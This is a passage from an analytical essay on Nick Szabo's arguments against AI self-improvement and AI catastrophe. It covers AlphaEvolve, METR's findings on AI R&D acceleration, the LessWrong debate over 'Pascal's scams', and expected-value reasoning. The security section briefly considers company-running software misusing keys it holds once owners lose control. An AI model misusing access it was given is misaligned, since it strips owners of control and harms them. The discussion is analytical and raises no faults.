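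AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the large matrix multiplications that Gemini relies on, which made one component 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A computer can time a component like this separately, so scoring each candidate doesn't require training a complete Gemini. This avoids most of the computation that Szabo thought made self-improvement hopeless. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. A year later, Google DeepMind reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2026) that it regularly used the system to help design its next AI chips.

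AI now improves the process that makes AI, but these gains are small. A training run that took 100 days now takes 99. For an intelligence explosion, the time saved would have to lead to further improvements at least as large.

Choosing the fitness function can still take much longer than the search. Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems and set up most of the experiments within hours. The system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Google DeepMind recommends the system for problems whose solutions a computer can verify, which include more than Koza's circuits. By 2026 AlphaEvolve had reduced one kind of error in DNA analysis by 30%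 and improved a logistics company's routes by 10.4%.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is more direct evidence on self-improvement. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Over eleven weeks, its staff interviewed about fifteen employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and studied the company's internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

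METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If Szabo was right that learning curves are logarithmic, progress should speed up only when computing power grows faster or researchers find better methods. In that case, METR's finding suggests that AI is helping researchers find better methods.

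The size of the effect is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that there is no clear bottleneck. Szabo had allowed for faster growth "for a time", so a doubling of the pace does not refute him. Evidence of a runaway would be a pace that keeps rising as each generation of models helps build the next. METR has measured one increase, but it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year, which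 makes Szabo's confidence that no runaway was coming harder to justify.

His argument about simulation fits the evidence better on tasks that a computer cannot check. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review on METR's newer tests, which include work that requires judgment. In one test, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation is much like designing a fitness function, which Szabo considered the hard part. As long as people have to do this work, their pace limits how fast AI can improve itself. But models could get better at it too, and nobody yet knows how far their progress on checkable tasks will carry over.

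Even if AI research keeps accelerating, its effects on the rest of society could arrive more slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative but expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit its effects more than progress in capabilities does. They reject the view, which they attribute to many AI chief executives, that superintelligence will remove these bottlenecks. Like Szabo, they expect gradual change, but their forecast depends on how institutions adapt and does not require AI progress to level off.

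### Jobs and ownership

Szabo thought that once specialized programs had taken almost all other jobs, people would mainly entertain and comfort each other, in businesses such as sports and nail salons. He called the loss of jobs "a boiling frog problem", because it would come one task at a time. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Arvind Narayanan (2026) similarly argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects the jobs of the future to be radically different.

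Szabo forecast that people would live like heirs to trust funds, on income from companies whose machines did the work. Those who owned no significant stock would polish the owners' nails or entertain them until they had saved enough to buy some. Emile thought this sounded close to what some believers in the singularity feared, that people would become obsolete as horses had. Szabo answered that horses became obsolete because they owned nothing, and that people would own the machines.

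This is reassuring only for people who have shares or can earn enough to buy them. If a small group owned most of the machines and everyone else competed to provide personal services, wages might be too low for anyone to save much. Szabo did not explain what would prevent this. Gradual change would give people more time to adjust, but it would not by itself spread ownership.

### Security and law

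Szabo said his forecast depended on people keeping control of their machines, control that some owners already lose because of poor security. He therefore thought the only useful questions were about computer security and property rights, and he dismissed discussion of an AI's "goals" as anthropomorphic. He argued that if security against malicious software could become as strong as good encryption, the software's intelligence and goals would not matter.

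Encryption can defeat an attacker who has only speed. A 256-bit key has about 1.2 × 10^77 possible values. Even Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, testing one key per operation at the physical limit, would need about 7 billion billion years to try them all. A clever attacker would look for a shortcut instead, but Szabo ruled this out by assuming that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but nobody has proved it. Their confidence in any particular system comes largely from years of failed attempts to break it, and smarter attackers can make better attempts.

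Szabo's conditional claim still holds, since an attacker cannot break a system that is truly infeasible to break. But an attacker can get around a sound cipher by exploiting a bug in the surrounding software, stealing a password or persuading an employee to hand over access. Software that runs a company for its owners would already hold many of the keys and could misuse them without breaking any encryption. The owners would then need to know what the software was likely to do with its access, which is close to the question about goals that Szabo had dismissed.

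On LessWrong, Szabo named law as the other subject most worth studying. He valued it because millions of very capable people had developed it over more than a thousand years and tested it against real behavior. Law could make owners pay for damage their machines cause, which would give them a reason to buy safer ones. But in Szabo's forecast the machines own nothing, so a fine would not deter them directly. The threat of a fine is also of little use once an owner has lost control.

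## Which remote dangers did he think worth acting on, and has his view of AI changed?

Szabo thought that some remote dangers deserved money, and his clearest example was an asteroid hitting the Earth. In a post of July 14, 2012, he explained how to tell these dangers from what he called "Pascal's scams", movements or belief systems that encourage people to hope for, or worry about, a very improbable outcome with enormous consequences. The name comes from Pascal's wager, in which the possible reward is infinite, but Szabo thought the finite versions did more harm in his own time. He compared such a belief to a virus whose carriers keep asking, "Yes, but what if?" Despite the word "scam", he did not say that the believers were lying.

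He began with the arithmetic that makes these beliefs attractive. A person with 1 chance in 1,000 of winning $1 billion has an expected gain of $1 million, so it seems worth spending almost that much effort to get it. With 1 chance in a billion, the expected gain is $1. In a lottery the odds are well defined, but elsewhere a low probability usually means that somebody has very little evidence. Szabo listed three problems that follow from this, and he later used them as tests:

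1. Nobody can feasibly tell a very improbable outcome from an extremely improbable one, so nobody knows whether to spend $1 million or $1. Szabo took the term "low-weight probabilities" from the mathematician James Franklin. It means estimates based on so little evidence that a small amount more could change them substantially.
2. The consequences are as uncertain as the odds. People may see only the good outcomes or only the bad ones, and something they do to prevent a disaster may bring it about.
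3. The believers cannot propose a clear experiment that would greatly lower their estimate. If one exists, it costs too much, or its results would come after the date by which they have already decided to act.

The Singularity Institute is a good example of the second problem, because it set out to speed up AI and later came to fear it. In the third problem, Szabo repeats the demand for experiments he had made to inventors in 2007.

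Nine days later Szabo published a list of further examples, many of which he considered more important than the "robot apocalypse". The fears included a financial crisis worse than 2008, the terrorist plots that people imagined after September 11, and claims that global warming had caused or would cause a particular disaster. The hopes included solar power satellites built from lunar materials and the late-1990s belief that internet commerce would replace ordinary shops. He also listed Drexler's nanotechnology, which in 1994 he had contrasted favorably with Pascal's wager.

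The list is uneven. Online shops did win a large share of retail trade, although this took longer than investors had hoped and they did not replace stores. Climate scientists can check their claims against long records of temperature and rainfall, so whether a claim about warming passes Szabo's tests depends on which disaster it concerns.

### Asteroids and the robot apocalypse

Szabo applied the tests to asteroids in the LessWrong thread *[LINK] Nick Szabo*, after another commenter raised the example. That commenter wrote that a search costing roughly $100 million had located more than 90% of the asteroids big enough to cause a mass extinction, and that one of these hits the Earth about every hundred million years. That is a chance of about 1 in a million per century.

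Szabo thought the danger of asteroid impacts was probably not a Pascal's scam. Asteroid orbits are fairly predictable, so astronomers can compute the odds from data, much as one can for a lottery. Engineers can simulate ways of deflecting an asteroid with reasonable accuracy, and can test them if necessary. (NASA tested one in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos, which changed the asteroid's orbit.) Best of all, in Szabo's view, more observation improves the estimate. He approved of most of the money having gone to looking for asteroids, since he thought people should understand a problem thoroughly before they speculate about solutions.

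The asteroid odds are a thousand times lower than those in his billion-dollar example. His objection was therefore to poor evidence, and he accepted small probabilities if they came from good data.

Szabo thought the robot apocalypse failed all three tests. There was no record from which to calculate its odds. It could happen in a "near-infinity" of imaginable ways, and its believers usually proposed no observations that would narrow these down. He expected dangers from specialized software to arrive first. These passed the tests because they appear gradually and people already have experience with them, so he advised working on them. If people could not make current algorithms "friendly", he wrote, they were very unlikely to succeed with the more specialized algorithms of the future.

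Szabo put most future diseases in the same category as robots. He accepted that there might be a threat, but said nobody had a general way to describe it specifically enough to distinguish it from every other imaginable disease. COVID-19 arrived eight years later and killed millions. Nobody in 2012 could have described that virus, but past epidemics made it reasonable to expect some serious new respiratory disease, and stocks of masks or faster ways to make vaccines would have helped against many possible ones. People can prepare for a type of danger without knowing which example of it they will face, but Szabo's tests make little allowance for this.

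He also advised spending more time learning what had actually happened in the world. This advice came from a wider view of knowledge, and he told LessWrong readers that they would understand him better if they read his older philosophical essays. In one, he argued that customs that evolve among people over many lifetimes can be too hard to work out from first principles, and too hard to refute because no experiment runs long enough. He therefore accepted some untestable beliefs, provided they had survived long use. A warning about a new technology has no such history. But a tradition can preserve only the lessons of disasters that somebody survived, so it is a poor guide to one that would kill everyone.

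### Does poor evidence make a danger less important?

Szabo's first test does not show that expected value is useless when the evidence is poor, though it may seem to. Suppose a person thinks the odds of winning the $1 billion are equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. The average is about 1 in 2,000, so the expected gain is about $500,000. This uncertainty has only halved the $1 million expected at odds of 1 in 1,000. The expected gain would fall to $10,000 only if the person were 99% sure that the lower odds were correct.

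Szabo also wrote that when evidence is poor, new evidence is as likely to divide a probability by some factor X as to multiply it by X. If the probability starts at 1 in a million and X is 1,000, new evidence is equally likely to raise it to 1 in 1,000 or lower it to 1 in a billion. The average of those two outcomes is about 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the starting figure. Anyone who expected this should have started with about 1 in 2,000.

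A coherent estimate already equals the average of what it may become. If q is the chance that the evidence multiplies the probability p by X, and otherwise divides it by X, then

p = q × Xp + (1 − q) × p/X,

which gives q = 1/(X + 1). In this example q is 1 in 1,001, so a decrease has to be a thousand times as likely as an increase. Learning more will usually make a small probability smaller, even when the first estimate was perfectly fair. Lottery tickets behave in the same way. The draw nearly always reduces the holder's chance to zero, but this doesn't make the ticket worthless beforehand.

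Szabo did add that a decrease was more likely, though his reason was human imagination and bias, and his case depends on this claim. People can invent disasters without limit, and the ones that spread may be the ones with the most exaggerated odds. If a movement's estimates are typically a hundred times too high, an expected value of $1 million is really $10,000. The size of the correction should depend on how often such warnings have been wrong. Szabo's list of hopes and fears that didn't come true is some evidence, but he picked the examples himself, most of them in hindsight. When another commenter on LessWrong dismissed the Singularity Institute as one more "prophetic" group, someone asked whether that category also included the nuclear activists of the 1930s and the environmentalists of the 1950s.

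Szabo made a related argument in 2011, that the average probability of all the disasters one could dream up is practically zero. This is true of detailed stories, since there are so many of them, but it doesn't follow that a whole type of disaster is improbable. If an AI catastrophe could happen in 1,000 mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance of one happening is 10%.

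Poor evidence can also be a reason to spend money on better evidence. Suppose that trying for the $1 billion costs $600,000, and that the odds are still equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. The expected gain is about $500,000, which is less than the cost, so trying isn't worthwhile. But a test that revealed the true odds would let the person try only if they were 1 in 1,000, for an expected profit of $400,000. There is a 50% chance of that, so the test is worth up to $200,000. Szabo would probably have agreed, given what he wrote about asteroid searches. He told people to stop worrying only when they could neither gather the information nor suggest an experiment. The disagreement is then over how often people are in that position, and what they should do when they are.

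### The dispute with the Singularity Institute

The argument had started a year and a half before the thread, in the comments on Szabo's 2011 post on the singularity. A commenter, Zach K, wrote that an unfriendly singularity could be so bad that even people who thought it very unlikely should be concerned. Zach K did not think the Singularity Institute's work on the problem was a waste, since the money was probably mostly private.

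Szabo answered that putting numbers on such guesses was false precision, because where somebody guesses 1%, a figure a thousand or even a million times smaller would be nearly as reasonable. He said that inventing a plausible catastrophe does not oblige skeptics to disprove it or pay to prevent it, and that the burden of proof is on whoever asks for the money. He doubted that the institute could make any significant positive difference, and thought its theorizing about AGI was "probably at best useless and at worst misleading". Tim May agreed, and compared working on the consequences of AI at that time to setting up a "Steam Age Institute" in 1800. He thought the best way to influence powerful AI was to become a leading contributor to the field.

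When David Gerard linked to Szabo's post on LessWrong in July 2012, he wrote that Szabo had confirmed he meant believers in the singularity, including Robin Hanson. Another reader pointed out that Szabo had never named anyone. One of the first replies in *[LINK] Nick Szabo* called the post a "terrible misrepresentation" if it was about the Singularity Institute. The commenter said Yudkowsky and his staff had explicitly rejected appeals to tiny probabilities and argued that the risks were quite probable. Zach K's comment shows that Szabo had not invented the argument he was attacking, but a supporter's comment is not the institute's position. Someone else complained that Yudkowsky had refused to give a probability or a date.

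Yudkowsky had himself presented this as a problem for expected value theory. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* credits him with a thought experiment in which a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. If the number is large enough, the theory seems to recommend paying, however unlikely it is that the mugger can carry out the threat. No infinities are involved, so the problem is separate from the one in Pascal's wager.

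It is unclear whether he ever answered Szabo directly. An older LessWrong post, *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, had already objected to the comparison with Pascal. It argues that known neuroscience gives reason to expect cryonics to work, provided that memories are stored the way scientists think and technology keeps advancing. It considers bad outcomes, such as a patient waking up in a dystopia and being unable to die, too exotic to cancel out the good ones. Szabo's second test is meant to catch this kind of judgment, because people who hope for an outcome tend to overlook the ways it could go wrong.

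A commenter on LessWrong suggested reserving the word "Pascalian" for cases where people consider an outcome impossible under their own model of the world and give it a small chance only because that model may be wrong. By this definition, a person who sees a real mechanism for AI catastrophe is not making Pascal's wager, even if the odds are low. Someone else noted that a listener who finds the mechanism unconvincing may still be in Pascal's position, whatever the institute believes.

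Even a probable danger doesn't justify a donation unless the donation would make a difference. Critics in the thread thought it extremely unlikely that a small group with few accomplishments could prevent an AI catastrophe when everyone else would not. A defender replied that there was no positive reason to think the problem hopeless. Physics rules out perpetual motion, but nobody knew whether Friendly AI was impossibly hard or could be solved with ordinary mathematics.

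The critics also counted it against the cause that no one else was working on it. One of them added that if others had been, the institute would probably not have been needed. A commenter, apparently Gwern, objected that an argument and its opposite could not both lead to the same conclusion. They can if the two cases fail for different reasons, but then no number of competing groups would have counted in the institute's favor.

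The commenter who brought up asteroids set a more useful standard. If preventing extinction is enormously valuable because of the future generations it would save, that is equally true whether the cause is machines, an asteroid or an engineered disease. The size of the stakes is therefore no reason to favor AI work, which has to offer a better chance per dollar than the alternatives rather than just "some nonzero chance".

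A rough calculation illustrates this standard. If the $100 million search made it possible to prevent every large impact for a century, each dollar removed a risk of about 1 in 100 trillion, ignoring the cost of deflecting the asteroids. A $1 million AI project would do as well if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million, but in 2012 nobody could measure whether any project had done so. The next dollar spent on asteroids would also do less than the first, because astronomers had already found most of the large ones.

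EA Forum compares the case for working on causes like these to the case for voting. One vote very rarely decides an election, but few people think voters are victims of Pascal's mugging. This is a good answer to anyone who ignores all small probabilities, but a weaker one to Szabo, since past elections provide plenty of data on how close results tend to be.

A commenter, probably Wei Dai, thought Szabo had identified unfortunate features of certain hopes and fears but had not shown that people should therefore ignore those hopes and fears. The commenter considered Pascal's wager an unsolved philosophical problem. Solving it would take a great deal of progress in decision theory, and also in ethics, because it was unclear how much value some outcomes should have. Until then, the commenter was inclined to divide resources among the philosophical problem, the most promising "wager" and ordinary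 priorities, but admitted knowing no good argument for or against this division.

When someone in the thread asked who values each dollar equally all the way up to $1 billion, Szabo conceded he should have mentioned that most people would not find a billion dollars a thousand times as useful as a million. He said this made no difference to the three tests.

### Are the odds still long?

Some leading AI researchers now give odds that are not tiny. In December 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told BBC radio that he saw a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades.

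A personal estimate like this is still a low-weight probability in Franklin's sense, and Szabo would probably call the figure false precision. But even 10% would have to be about 100,000 times too high for the danger to be as improbable as a large asteroid impact in the next century. If Hinton's estimate is ten times too high, the chance of extinction is still 1% to 2%, far above the asteroid risk that governments already pay to reduce. A skeptic who dismisses the danger as a Pascal's scam now has to explain why such estimates are wrong by several orders of magnitude, not just point out that they are uncertain.

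The third test has also become easier to pass. In 2012, researchers had no system resembling an AGI to experiment on. They can now study how capable general models behave and whether a proposed safeguard works on them. Szabo recommended such empirical work, though he expected it to concern specialized programs. Results from today's models may not hold for much more capable ones, so the most serious claims remain hard to test in advance.

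### Has Szabo changed his mind?

Searches turn up no dated statement by Szabo since 2020 about language models, the risk of an AI catastrophe or the regulation of AI. A reader signing as "R" later asked under his 2011 post whether advances at Google's DeepMind had made Szabo reconsider his position on general AI. An archived copy of the page shows no reply.
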